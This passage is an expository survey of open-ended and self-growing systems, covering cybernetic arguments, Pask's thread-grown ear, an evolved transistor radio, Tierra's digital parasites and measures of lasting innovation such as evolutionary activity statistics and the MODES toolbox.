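# Open-ended and self-growing AI systems, and the difficulty of evaluating them

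## What open-ended and self-growing systems are

An open-ended system keeps producing new and increasingly complex things without a fixed end point. Life on Earth is the standard example, since evolution has produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain over several billion years and is still going. A self-growing system adds to or redesigns its own parts, such as its sensors, neural network structure or program code, while it runs. The two properties often occur together, but a network that adds units until it has mastered one task and then stops is self-growing without being open-ended.

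The study of such systems began mostly in artificial life, a field whose researchers try to recreate features of living things in software, hardware and chemistry. The phrase "open-ended evolution" was in use there by 1991, according to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024). Some AI researchers have since taken up the idea as a possible route to general intelligence.

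Researchers who want open-ended AI hope to set up conditions and let a system grow in them, much as a gardener tends a garden that seeds itself. She chooses the soil, puts up a fence and pulls out what she dislikes, but she does not decide where each poppy comes up, and she may later find a plant that she never sowed. Most machines are made more like a flat-pack bookcase, whose maker draws every panel and screw hole before anyone cuts the wood. The buyer can check the finished bookcase against the drawing, but the gardener has no drawing to check her garden against. The conditions that researchers set up are part of the system's environment, which is everything outside the system that it can sense, act on or face as a test. An artifact is any product that someone then judges, whether an organism, a task or a program.

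### Three arguments from the 1940s to the 1960s

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann contrasted two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus rules for building it. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the last. Yet animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants become far more complicated.

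Von Neumann proposed that an automaton (a machine that runs by itself according to rules) with fewer than a certain number of parts can only build things simpler than itself. Above that threshold, it can build automata that match or exceed its own complexity, and the process can become, in his word, "explosive". He pictured the automaton floating in a container with an unlimited supply of a dozen or so kinds of elementary part, which it picks up and joins together. It works from a coded description of the machine to be built and passes a copy of that description to its offspring, so later generations inherit accidental changes in the description, as they would mutations. The university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* say that he regarded self-replication alone as trivial, since crystals replicate without growing more complex.

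Von Neumann guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but he admitted that he had no good estimate, and he had no exact definition of the "complication" he was comparing. His automaton could arrange neurons, muscles and connectors in new ways but could not make a new kind of part. He conceded that starting from ready-made parts left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

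The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), asked in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947) whether a machine could follow fixed laws and still spontaneously change its own organisation. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962), he concluded that strictly speaking no machine organises itself. He defined a machine's organisation as the rule that takes each of its states to the next. If this rule changes, no state of the machine can have caused the change, because the rule already includes what each state leads to. The cause must therefore lie outside the machine, so a machine can appear to organise itself only when it is coupled to a second machine. The homeostat, Ashby's own model of an adapting organism, fits this argument because it adapted through an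 upper level that reset the lower level at random.

Whether a machine changes itself depends partly on where one draws its boundary. A program that edits its own code follows a fixed rule at the level of the processor and a changing rule at the level of the code. But Ashby's argument still leaves the practical question of where the change came from when any machine is said to have redesigned itself.

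Heinz von Foerster, who ran a laboratory for biological computing at Illinois, reached a similar conclusion from physics. He opened an address in Chicago in May 1959, reprinted in von Foerster (2003), with the thesis "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" His proof starts with a system and its environment sealed together in a box. If the system is organising itself, its entropy, or disorder, is falling. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the whole box cannot fall, so the environment must be growing more disordered. If the system is sealed off alone, the same law applies to it, and it cannot become more ordered. Von Foerster still used the term "self-organizing" for a system that "eats energy and order from its environment".

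He also proposed a measure of order, R = 1 − H/Hmax, based on Claude Shannon's information theory. H is the system's entropy, the uncertainty about what states its elements are in, and Hmax is its maximum possible value. R runs from 0 for complete disorder to 1 for perfect order, and a system organises itself while R is rising. R can rise because H falls while Hmax stays constant, as when the elements form ties that restrict one another, or because Hmax rises while H stays constant, as when the system takes in new elements and fits them into the existing order. For example, if H is 2 bits and Hmax is 4 bits, R is 0.5. If the system then absorbs new elements until Hmax reaches 8 bits, and H is still 2, R rises to 0.75. Sand poured into a bucket does not organise itself in this sense, because the loose grains raise H as well as Hmax.

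Ashby would not have counted an increase in Hmax as organisation. In a 1961 handout, which the Principia Cybernetica Web quotes, he held that Hmax can increase only if someone redefines the system, so only a fall in H shows organisation. The disagreement matters for machines that grow new parts. If a machine adds a sensor and puts it to orderly use, it has made progress by von Foerster's measure. Ashby would treat it as a different machine, so a before-and-after comparison would no longer measure the same system.

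### Proposals for growing an intelligence

The computer scientist Jeff Clune makes the most direct modern case for growing AI instead of building it. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes mainstream research as a "manual" route in two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as a kind of memory, a way of directing attention, or a method of exploring. Then they have to combine the blocks. Clune thinks people underrate this second phase. The blocks interact in ways that are hard to predict, dozens or hundreds of them may be necessary, and the most ambitious combinations he could cite had about six to thirteen.

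His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, a comparatively simple program that learns to produce general intelligence. It rests on what he calls three pillars:

- learned architectures, where an algorithm searches for the arrangement of layers and connections in a neural network, which engineers otherwise choose;
- learned learning algorithms, where the rule by which a network changes with experience is itself a product of training;
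- generated environments, where an algorithm produces the worlds and problems in which the learners train.

Clune judged the generation of environments to be the hardest of these and the least studied.

Clune gives two main reasons for expecting AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) to work. The first is that in machine learning, learned solutions have repeatedly overtaken hand-designed ones. Computer vision engineers first wrote whole systems by hand, then wrote only the features (such as edge detectors) and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 trained entire systems from data. The second is that the method has already worked once, when Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind. Clune thought it more likely than not that an AI-GA would reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

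Both reasons are incomplete. In the vision example, people still supplied the goal through labelled pictures, and an algorithm that generates its own problems has to work without that help. Evolution proves that the approach can work with what Clune himself calls unfathomable amounts of computation, but it doesn't show whether anyone can find a version that needs little enough computation to be practical. People also still have to write the outer algorithm, decide which architectures it can search, and set the rules by which it makes environments.

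In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels criticize Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition presupposes an agent with a clear boundary, an existing environment, and goals that somebody has already fixed. Weinbaum and Veitas object that a goal amounts to a problem to be solved, and that much of intelligence lies in how problems come to be identified. They argue that a "universal goal" covering all the others cannot repair the definition, because any actual course of action that serves some goals will damage others. The definition also does not work well for two agents whose goals form as they interact.

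Weinbaum and Veitas propose defining intelligence as the process by which agents, boundaries and goals form, which they call open-ended intelligence. Their criticism of Legg and Hutter's definition is stronger than their replacement for it. Legg and Hutter do leave out where goals come from, but Weinbaum and Veitas admit that their own concept can never be spoken of clearly, and it gives experimenters nothing to count. Researchers who build artificial worlds and observe how they stop producing anything new do provide something to count.

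### What evolution needs in order to keep going

Nearly all such worlds borrow the ideas of variation and selection from biology. Variation means that new artifacts differ from the ones they derive from, for example because a program copies a design with random changes. Selection means that only some artifacts become the source of the next ones. Together with heredity, which means that offspring resemble their parents, these are the textbook conditions for evolution. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, says they are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for the open-ended kind. Experience with evolutionary programs supports this, since they typically converge on one solution or get stuck.

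Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, attribute part of this to selection towards an objective. Suppose a program breeds simulated creatures for running speed and one of them grows the beginnings of a wing. The stub does not make the creature faster, so the program discards it, along with anything that might have evolved from it. An artifact that is valuable mainly because it can lead to something better is called a stepping stone. To keep stepping stones, a system needs an archive, a stored collection of earlier artifacts that it can return to. Picbreeder, a website from Kenneth Stanley's laboratory, has such a collection. Visitors pick images they like and breed variants from them, and the collection has grown to include insects, animals and faces.

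Novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, drops the objective and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Starting with simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that walked significantly better on average than robots selected for how well they walked. The method still stops finding new behaviors eventually, usually within days according to Stanley and colleagues. There are only so many sensible ways to walk or places to go in a maze, so the search can't keep producing new solutions indefinitely unless the problem changes too.

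*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) draws on such observations to propose four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must meet.

1. Individuals must satisfy some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth an organism has to grow a working reproductive apparatus, and no lineage lasts without one. It follows that the very first individual must already meet the criterion, or nothing ever reproduces.
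2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. Giraffes walk to the trees. A programmer who assigned each creature its place would have to foresee opportunities that do not exist yet.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no built-in ceiling. A child with twenty toy bricks will run out of new buildings sooner or later, however inventive she is, and a child who can always fetch more bricks need not.

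The list deliberately leaves out fitness in the usual sense, a score that ranks individuals against one another. Nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones, so any ranking risks cutting off a promising line, while a minimal criterion excludes only trivial individuals.

To test the conditions, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels. Each creature gets one attempt to plant itself, and it can reproduce only if its colours match those of the spot it has chosen. Creatures that plant successfully become part of the world, so one with a new colour creates a place for others to plant. Soros and Stanley looked for continuing new behaviour with all four conditions in force, and when they removed one condition, evolution stagnated. This supports the claim that the removed condition matters, but only in one world designed for the test. They left open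 whether the four conditions together are sufficient, and Stanley later allowed that a system might do without the third if every individual can interact with every other.

### Why ordinary tests fit badly

An exam or a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems) has a target fixed in advance. This works when the desired result is known. When a system is supposed to produce things nobody specified, whoever writes the test has to guess what will turn up, and the test will miss whatever the guess left out. A score also undervalues stepping stones, the intermediate results that make later ones possible. Breeding animals for speed, for example, would eliminate those with the stub of a wing, even though the stub might eventually lead to flight. Fixed tests can still show whether a particular robot gets through a particular maze, but such results are weak evidence of whether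 the process that made the robot will go on to make anything else.

Without a target, researchers need another way to recognize an open-ended system, and they have not agreed on one. Soros and colleagues set out several rival definitions. One requires new kinds of adaptation to new kinds of challenge, another requires new forms that never settle into a stable optimum, and a third requires that complexity could increase indefinitely. A system that endlessly produced new forms, all equally simple, would meet the second definition but might well fail the third. They also find no agreed quantitative measure. Part of the difficulty is that whether something counts as an innovation depends on its surroundings. Stanley and colleagues give the example of bicycle gears, which are an advance only where there are hills and people who want to climb them. More recent formal definitions include an observer,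 a person or program that tries to predict what the system will produce next.

An experiment cannot show that a system would never stop producing new things, because every experiment ends. It is easier to show that a system is not open-ended. In 2015, Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar and Charles Ofria proposed looking for signs of this, such as a population that has stopped changing or no longer yields anything new. A system's plateau is the point after which it produces nothing new by the chosen measure.

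Four questions make it possible to compare systems as different as a chemical cell and a program that rewrites its own code:

1. What did the system design for itself, and what did its makers supply? Von Neumann's automaton would have arranged its parts, but he chose the kinds of part.
2. What did it take from its environment? Ashby and von Foerster give reason to expect that the answer is never "nothing", and the source may be a person who rewards some results and ignores others.
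3. How did anyone measure its growth? A rising count of parts, a higher score on a fixed task and a stream of unfamiliar behaviour are different kinds of evidence.
4. Where did the growth stop, and was it the system, the environment or the experimenters' budget that ran out?

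## Two devices that built their own sensors: Pask's ear and the evolved radio

Most machines can sense only what an engineer has equipped them to sense. A thermostat registers temperature because somebody fitted a thermometer, and it will never start to detect light. There are two well-known exceptions. In the late 1950s, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask grew a network of metal threads in a dish, and it came to respond to sound. About forty years later, a program searching for a useful transistor circuit produced one that picked up radio waves, although it had not been set up to find a radio.

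### Pask's electrochemical ear

Pask had already built machines that adapted to their users, including a light show that followed musicians and a trainer for keypunch operators. Both took input through a channel he had fixed in advance, a microphone for the light show and a keyboard for the trainer. Pask and his friend Stafford Beer, who did operations research for a steel company, then looked for a material that would develop its own functions (Bird and Di Paolo, *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, 2008). Beer fed iron filings to water fleas and steered the fleas with magnets, until the uneaten filings disrupted the colony. Pask had more success with a metal salt.

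Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a power supply that could deliver only a limited current. Where current flows between two electrodes, iron comes out of the solution and forms a thread along the line of strongest current. The thread conducts much better than the liquid around it, so later current tends to take the same path. But the solution is acidic and dissolves the iron, so a thread lasts only while enough current runs through it.

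A growing thread puts out many fine branches, most of which dissolve. Threads compete because the current is limited. Each thread acts as an extension of its electrode, so the existing network influences where the next thread grows. When Pask and Beer cut out a piece of thread, the network repaired itself. Iron built up on one side of the gap and dissolved on the other, so the gap travelled along the thread until it disappeared. In *The Natural History of Networks* (1960), Pask also describes an amplifier at each electrode that stores energy and releases it in pulses. A pulse arriving through a thread can set off another amplifier, so the network carries signals while it is still growing.

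Pask trained the network by controlling its total current. When it did what he wanted, he raised the current, which allowed more thread to form and brought more amplifiers into use. This reward did not specify what the network should build.

In his explanation of how a sensor forms, a thread network is slightly sensitive to many things, including vibration and acidity. If a vibration shifts the currents a little and the trainer rewards the result, the structures active at that moment can develop further, so the region that responded to the vibration grows. It then responds more strongly to the next vibration and receives more current. A disturbance that brings no reward has little lasting effect.

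In the discussion after Pask's paper, the chairman asked whether he had tried stimuli such as acidity, and Pask replied that he had made an ear and a magnetic receptor. After roughly half a day of training, the ear could tell a tone of about 50 cycles per second from one of about 100. Once the network had learned to respond to sound at all, it learned more quickly to tell two sounds apart. Pask described the ear as a gap in the threads, with small fibres in the gap that resonated with the sound.

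Pask called this reply a "qualitative assertion" and said he could not give more detail. His paper includes neither error rates nor the number of trials. Much of the rest of the story comes from a memoir that Beer published in 2001, which Bird and Di Paolo quote at length. Beer recalled a night in 1956 or 1957 when the two men hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London, picked up the dawn traffic, and watched the cell respond. He could not remember exactly how they had rewarded it. Later accounts also credit Pask with a device sensitive to acidity, which he did not mention when the chairman asked.

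Pask continued this work in von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois, but Bird and Di Paolo found no clear record of the experimental details and knew of no independent replication, so the claim that the threads learned to tell two tones apart rests mainly on Pask's own account. There is better evidence that the threads grew, because *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) includes photographs of one growing in copper sulphate.

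### A transistor circuit that picked up radio

The evolved radio is much better documented. It came from hardware evolution, in which a program breeds designs for electronic circuits and tests each one on a real device. Adrian Thompson had earlier used the method to configure a small corner of a chip to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. His circuit had none of the timing components an engineer would use, and it seems to have relied on a stray electrical property of the silicon.

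Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a resistor and a capacitor, which stores charge. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell gave his program only transistors. His "evolvable motherboard" held ten of them, linked through a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches. A computer could change the circuit by setting the switches, which took less than a thousandth of a second.

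A genetic algorithm, a program that applies variation and selection to designs written as strings of numbers, chose the settings. It favoured the strings whose circuits scored well. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the score for any signal above 60 Hz as

fitness = a + k × (fmin / fmax) × (ftarget − |ftarget − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and ftarget is the desired 25 kHz. fmin and fmax are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings that the program took over about two thousandths of a second. The constant k converts frequency into a voltage. The second term has its full value for a steady 25 kHz signal, and two-thirds of that value for a signal that averages 25 kHz but swings between 20 and 30 kHz. At 60 Hz or below, the score is only a, so the 50 Hz hum of the British mains doesn't count as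 oscillation.

To get the search started, Layzell used the term a to reward any strong output, even noise. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so in early trials that rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their signals were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals held steady just long enough to pass a 2-millisecond test.

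To receive radio, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks printed on the board served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near, and fell again if the person was electrically earthed. This confirms that the input was very sensitive, but not that the computers were the source of the signals. Bird and Layzell write only that "it seems" the circuits amplified radio signals, and they report no trial with the computers switched off.

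### What the devices have in common

Bird and Layzell name three properties that a device needs if selection is to shape it into a new kind of sensor:

1. It is situated in the physical world. Sound reached Pask's dish and radio waves reached the motherboard without anyone having to represent them in a program.
2. Its basic parts have no fixed function. An iron thread could serve as a wire or as part of an ear, and a switch meant only to make connections could become the input of a radio.
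3. Those parts are sensitive to many influences. Pask's threads responded to temperature, vibration, chemistry and magnetic fields.

Engineers usually try to remove the last two properties. Pask observed that a valve (vacuum tube) is a bad valve to the extent that it also responds to temperature or vibration. Conventional design makes a circuit predictable by giving each part one job and shielding it from everything else, which also prevents the part from becoming a sensor for something new.

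Two cases are too few to show that all three properties are necessary. Bird and Layzell identified the properties by looking back at devices that had worked. They did not test the properties by removing them one at a time, which is how Soros and Stanley tested their conditions in Chromaria.

### New sensors and new uses of old ones

Peter Cariani, a hearing researcher who helped revive interest in Pask's work, classified such devices by which of their parts can change. Cariani (1998) divides an organism or robot into sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world) and a coordinating part that links sensing to action. In a simple industrial robot, all three are fixed. A learning machine changes its coordinating part, so it may respond differently to the same input after training. A more adaptive device also changes its sensors or effectors, which alters what it can detect or do.

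The distinction matters because computation cannot recover information that the sensors never collected. If ripe and unripe tomatoes do not differ in weight or width, a sorting machine that measures only those two things will not learn to separate them, however long it trains. Adding a colour sensor makes the task easy, but normally a human designer has to notice what is missing and add it. A device that can find the missing measurement for itself has a degree of what Cariani calls "epistemic autonomy": it depends less on its designer for the kinds of information it receives.

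Bird and colleagues compare this to an alphabet. A device that adapts only its computations can form new words from its existing letters, while a device that makes sensors can add letters. Their example is the Khepera, a small research robot with eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings. Software can combine these readings in an enormous number of ways, but it cannot enable the robot to detect sound.

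Organisms build new sensors too. Cariani gives the example of the immune system, which keeps producing altered antibodies and makes more of those that bind well to an invader. He also points out that there are easier ways to sense something new, without growing a new sense organ. A person with a Geiger counter can detect radiation through ordinary hearing, and a child can learn about an object by poking it.

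Cariani also says that a new sensor is useful only if the rest of the system can act on the distinctions it makes. If Pask's report is accurate, the ear meets this requirement, because the device responded differently to two tones. The radio meets it less well, because it fed an amplified signal straight to its output and did not use the signal to decide anything. The radio shows that selection can create a new sensitivity that nobody specified, but it is a weaker example of a device learning about its surroundings.

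### What the score did not reveal

A researcher who looked only at the fitness scores would have counted some of the radios as promising oscillators, because the score measured the output briefly and did not record where the signal came from. A longer test might have excluded these particular circuits, but only someone who already suspected that the signal came from outside the circuit would have known to check.

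Even the oscilloscope sometimes affected the circuits it was measuring. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that used it as part of their path to earth and stopped working when he unplugged it. There is a similar doubt about Pask's ear, because without a full record of the set-up, it is hard to know whether the cell responded to vibrations in the liquid or to electrical interference from the equipment that made the tones.

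The genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite careful filtering of the power supply. They started again, with the iron on or off, only if the computer reset the switches in their original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30%. Bird and Layzell reasonably compare such circuits to organisms that specialise in a stable habitat. A test in one room on one afternoon is therefore weak evidence of how a circuit will behave elsewhere.

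People decided what to reward but left the devices some freedom in how to achieve it. Pask raised the current when he saw the behaviour he wanted, and Layzell wrote the fitness formula. Pask reported that an adaptive teaching machine could replace the trainer, but somebody still had to build that machine and set its goal.

The reward may also have limited how far the growth could go. Pask expected his networks to keep replacing crude sensors with better ones while keeping the older versions in reserve, but he did not report seeing this happen. He also thought that training towards a specific goal could turn a self-organizing network into an ordinary learning machine with a fixed set of parts. Layzell's search did not select for better receivers, because its formula rewarded a strong, steady 25 kHz signal, not reception itself. Both devices are therefore evidence of self-growth but not of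 open-endedness.

### Could a simulation do the same?

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new sensor. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, and must leave out most of the world to keep the computation manageable. The simulated device can then use only the interactions the programmer included. The real circuits used radio emissions from computers across the room, which nobody simulating an oscillator would think to include.

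Their own simulations give this argument some support. They modelled an evolved oscillator with all the stray capacitance they expected it to have, and the model did not oscillate. A model of a circuit that relied on the oscilloscope did work when they added a resistance to represent the instrument, but by then they knew that the oscilloscope mattered.

The argument is weaker as a claim about what is possible in principle. If a simulation calculated the electric and magnetic fields throughout a room from the laws of physics, a metal track could act as an aerial even though no programmer had specified one. The programmer would have fixed the laws, but the real motherboard also obeyed fixed laws. It also had a finite number of possible settings, since its 1,500 on-off switches allowed at most 2^1,500 combinations. The open part of the experiment was how the room would affect each circuit. Reproducing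 this in software would take an enormous amount of computation, and the programmer would have to model every physical influence that might matter.

Pask was more willing to allow a computer equivalent. He held that a process that creates new parts can always be replaced by one that activates parts from a large existing stock. His example of a self-organizing system on a computer was Pandemonium, Oliver Selfridge's pattern-recognition program. He required that reward still mean permission to grow, for instance by taking over more storage, and that the stock of parts be indefinitely large. A program like this can extend its own structure, but if its input comes from a conventional microphone or camera, its designer has still chosen its senses. According to Bird and colleagues, whether computation alone can produce new basic elements is undecided and controversial.

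Later research has mostly avoided the difficulty by letting programs arrange sensors that people supply. *Metasensor* (Braccini, 2024) reviews several examples. In one, a genetic algorithm set the positions and ranges of a robot's sensors along with its controller, and the resulting robots used only some of the available sensors. Another robot reshaped the tool at the end of its arm by squeezing out a thermoplastic adhesive. This is closer to physical construction, but Braccini considers the process costly and hard to apply to other tasks.

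Braccini proposes adding a layer between a robot's surroundings and its existing controller. The layer has a wide range of sensors and a network with some memory, and it searches for a way of interpreting the sensors' signals that makes the robot perform its task. The controller stays the same, which could help when engineers cannot replace the software of a robot already in use. Braccini presents the design without experiments. Since a designer would still install the sensors, a software version would mainly find new uses for signals that were already available. Braccini suggests that building the layer in hardware would let researchers investigate whether a robot can get beyond this limit.

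## Digital organisms and the counting of lasting innovations

In the early 1990s, some artificial life researchers filled a computer's memory with programs that copied themselves. They gave the programs no reward, whereas Pask had rewarded his threads by hand and Layzell had scored his circuits with a formula. The programs evolved in ways nobody had planned, but after a while they stopped producing anything new. Researchers then needed a way to distinguish a lasting innovation from random change.

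### Tierra and its parasites

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. It ran in a block of computer memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, allocated a free stretch of memory of that size, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as a separate program.

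The programs took turns on the processor. When the memory filled, Tierra deleted programs, generally the oldest first. Random errors changed instructions in memory and during copying. Tierra gave the programs no score, so a variant spread only if it left more copies than its rivals.

Shorter programs take less time to copy, so they soon became common. Then programs of only 45 instructions appeared, which had lost their copying routine. Tierra let any program run its neighbours' code, so these programs used the copying routine of a longer program nearby. Ray called them parasites. They could not reproduce without hosts, so their numbers fell whenever hosts became scarce.

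Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. Others, called "hyper-parasites", exploited them. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, it lost control of its processor time and made copies of the hyper-parasite. Later, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only beside close relatives, and 27-instruction cheats exploited them. Ray also found a self-sufficient program of 22 instructions, which copied itself nearly six times as fast as the ancestor.

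Ray supplied the ancestor, the instruction set and the memory rules, but he did not write a parasite. The programs had become part of one another's environment, and a parasite could use its host's copying routine.

According to *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a workshop in York, every run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neutral, meaning no better or worse at surviving than existing ones. Russell Standish measured the information content of Tierra's programs and found no growth in their complexity. One likely reason for the plateau is that the programs had nothing to do except copy themselves, so once they were short and could cope with their neighbours, they had little left to improve.

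### Evolutionary activity statistics

In 1991, the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a way to measure such a plateau. They reasoned that a useless mutation usually disappears quickly, while a useful one tends to stay, so their evolutionary activity statistics record how long things last. The version that Bedau and his colleagues later developed has four steps.

1. Choose the components to follow. These might be genes, whole programs or species.
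2. Give each component a counter, and add one at every census in which the component is present. The counter is the component's activity.
3. Make a shadow run, a copy of the system with selection switched off. Births, deaths and mutations happen at the same rate as in the real run, but chance decides which individuals reproduce or die. The counters in the shadow run show how long components last by luck, and the researcher sets a threshold that very few of them reach.
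4. Count the new components in the real run whose counters reach the threshold.

Suppose a researcher takes ten censuses of a small population of programs, using whole programs as components. In the shadow run, 38 of 40 components disappear before their counters get past 3, so she sets the threshold at 4. The real run looks like this:

| Program | Censuses in which it is present | Final counter | Reaches 4 at census |
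|---|---|---|---|
| A (the ancestor) | 1 to 10 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 2 | never |
| C | 3 to 9 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 | never |
| E | 6 to 10 | 5 | 9 |

A was there from the start, so the run has two lasting innovations, C and E. C still counts although it later died out. If the researcher continues the run to census 50 and no other program reaches the threshold, the run plateaued at census 9.

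The statistics also include the number of components present and their total activity. At census 10, only A and E survive, with a total activity of 15 and a mean of 7.5. Bedau and his colleagues called a system's evolution unbounded if new components kept crossing the threshold and total activity kept rising without levelling off.

The same run can produce a different result if the researcher chooses other components. Suppose all five programs use the same 20 instructions in different orders. If she counts single instructions, she finds no innovation, because all 20 were present at the first census. She can also choose components that are too fine. If harmless mutations change the exact text of E every two censuses, no single version of it reaches 4, and E disappears from the results even though its useful behaviour remains.

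At the York workshop, the computer scientist David Ackley objected that the method requires researchers to know in advance what the components are. It could therefore miss a major transition, in which separate individuals become parts of a new kind of individual. For example, single cells became parts of multicellular animals, and a researcher who kept counting only cells would not count the animals.

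Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to the fossil record and to Evita, a system similar to Tierra but without parasites. They found that the number of components levelled off in Evita but not in the fossils. Tim Taylor obtained results like Evita's from Cosmos, his elaboration of Tierra's design. These results suggest that the number would also level off in Tierra, although Bedau and colleagues did not test it.

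For the fossils, they used taxonomic families as components and had no shadow run for comparison. They argued that a family has to be fairly successful to appear in the fossil record. This is reasonable, but it means life on Earth passed an easier version of the test than the artificial systems faced.

### Geb and the meaning of a pass

Alastair Channon's Geb was the first artificial system to be classified as open-ended using these statistics. It is a simulated world of agents, each controlled by a neural network that develops from its genes. The agents move, fight and reproduce, and Geb has no outside formula for scoring them. An agent's success depends on the other agents, so each improvement changes the conditions for the others. Channon reported that the agents evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another.

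Channon also made the test stricter. Over a long run, a shadow population drifts away from the real one until it is no longer a fair guide to what chance would do there, so he reset the shadow at intervals to match the real population. When Taylor and colleagues wrote their report, Geb was the only system known to have passed the stricter test. Peter-Paul Pichler's simulated ecosystem had passed the original test, but Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to run the stricter one on it.

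Researchers dispute what a pass proves. In 2005 Andrew Stout and Lee Spector tried to make systems that nobody would consider lifelike pass the test, and found that Channon's changes mattered a good deal to its resistance to such attempts. Channon pointed out that adaptations can keep appearing for a trivial reason. If selection favours longer strings of ones and zeros, each longer string is a new adaptation, and the process can continue until memory runs out. He therefore wanted evidence that adaptive success accumulates, as well as that new traits appear.

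Geb's behaviours also became harder to recognise by eye as they evolved. The statistics showed that something was persisting more than chance would explain, but observers could not readily tell what it was good for. Channon said in York that no one had yet conclusively observed a long evolutionary sequence of new behaviours in any such system.

He later tested whether Geb's most complex individuals would become more complex in a larger system. They did when he increased both the size of the world and the maximum size of the neural networks, but only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of complexity. This growth has no ceiling in principle, but the computation it requires soon becomes impractical. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes faster growth in complexity as the most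 significant of five challenges that Channon identified for the field.

### Avida and the MODES toolbox

Avida developed from the same idea as Tierra, but its programs can earn extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues, the most demanding operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 populations that received no reward for simpler operations. Evolving the simpler operations first made the most demanding one easier to reach, and the researchers had chosen which simpler operations to reward.

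Ofria also published the MODES toolbox in 2019 with Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar and Michael Wiser. It separates open-endedness into four measurements and uses ancestry instead of a shadow run to filter out short-lived variants.

The filter starts with the organisms alive now and traces their ancestry back by a fixed interval. If the interval is 1,000 generations and the population has reached generation 5,000, MODES examines only the members of generation 4,000 that still have descendants. A mutant that appeared in generation 3,990 is excluded if its line died out by generation 4,200.

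The toolbox then compares these filtered populations over time:

- Change is the number of types present now that were absent at the previous measurement.
- Novelty is the number of types that have not appeared at any earlier measurement. A population that alternates between two types has change but no novelty.
- Complexity is the amount of useful information in the most complex organism. In Avida, researchers can estimate it by disabling instructions one at a time and counting those whose loss lowers fitness.
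- Ecology is the diversity of types that coexist, which MODES calculates as Shannon entropy. Two equally common types give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

A system may stop progressing in one of four respects (change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity) while it continues in another, and a single verdict can hide which has stopped. Dolson argued in York that the four partly depend on one another, since novelty requires change, and growth in either complexity or ecological diversity requires novelty.

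Avida suits these measurements because its programs are easy to take apart and the software can record every birth. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) used a similar complexity measurement in DISHTINY, a simulation in which digital cells form multicellular groups. They first disabled each instruction that seemed to have no effect on a cell's behaviour in a test on a 100-cell grid over 2,048 updates. When the altered cells competed with the originals, 21 of the disabled instructions turned out to matter. The first test was probably too short, or its grid too small, to show their effects.

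DISHTINY runs in parallel on several processors, and Moreno and colleagues did not keep a complete record of ancestry. They reconstructed family relationships afterwards from differences between genomes. The filter in the MODES toolbox depends on a complete ancestry record, which a system designed for speed may be unable to supply.

Moreno and colleagues identified ten distinct body forms in the population they studied. They found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related and sometimes moved in different directions, so one of these measurements cannot safely be used in place of the others. Because they chose this population from 40 for its unusual asymmetrical shape, the result does not show how common the pattern is.

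### A very simple system that meets the requirements

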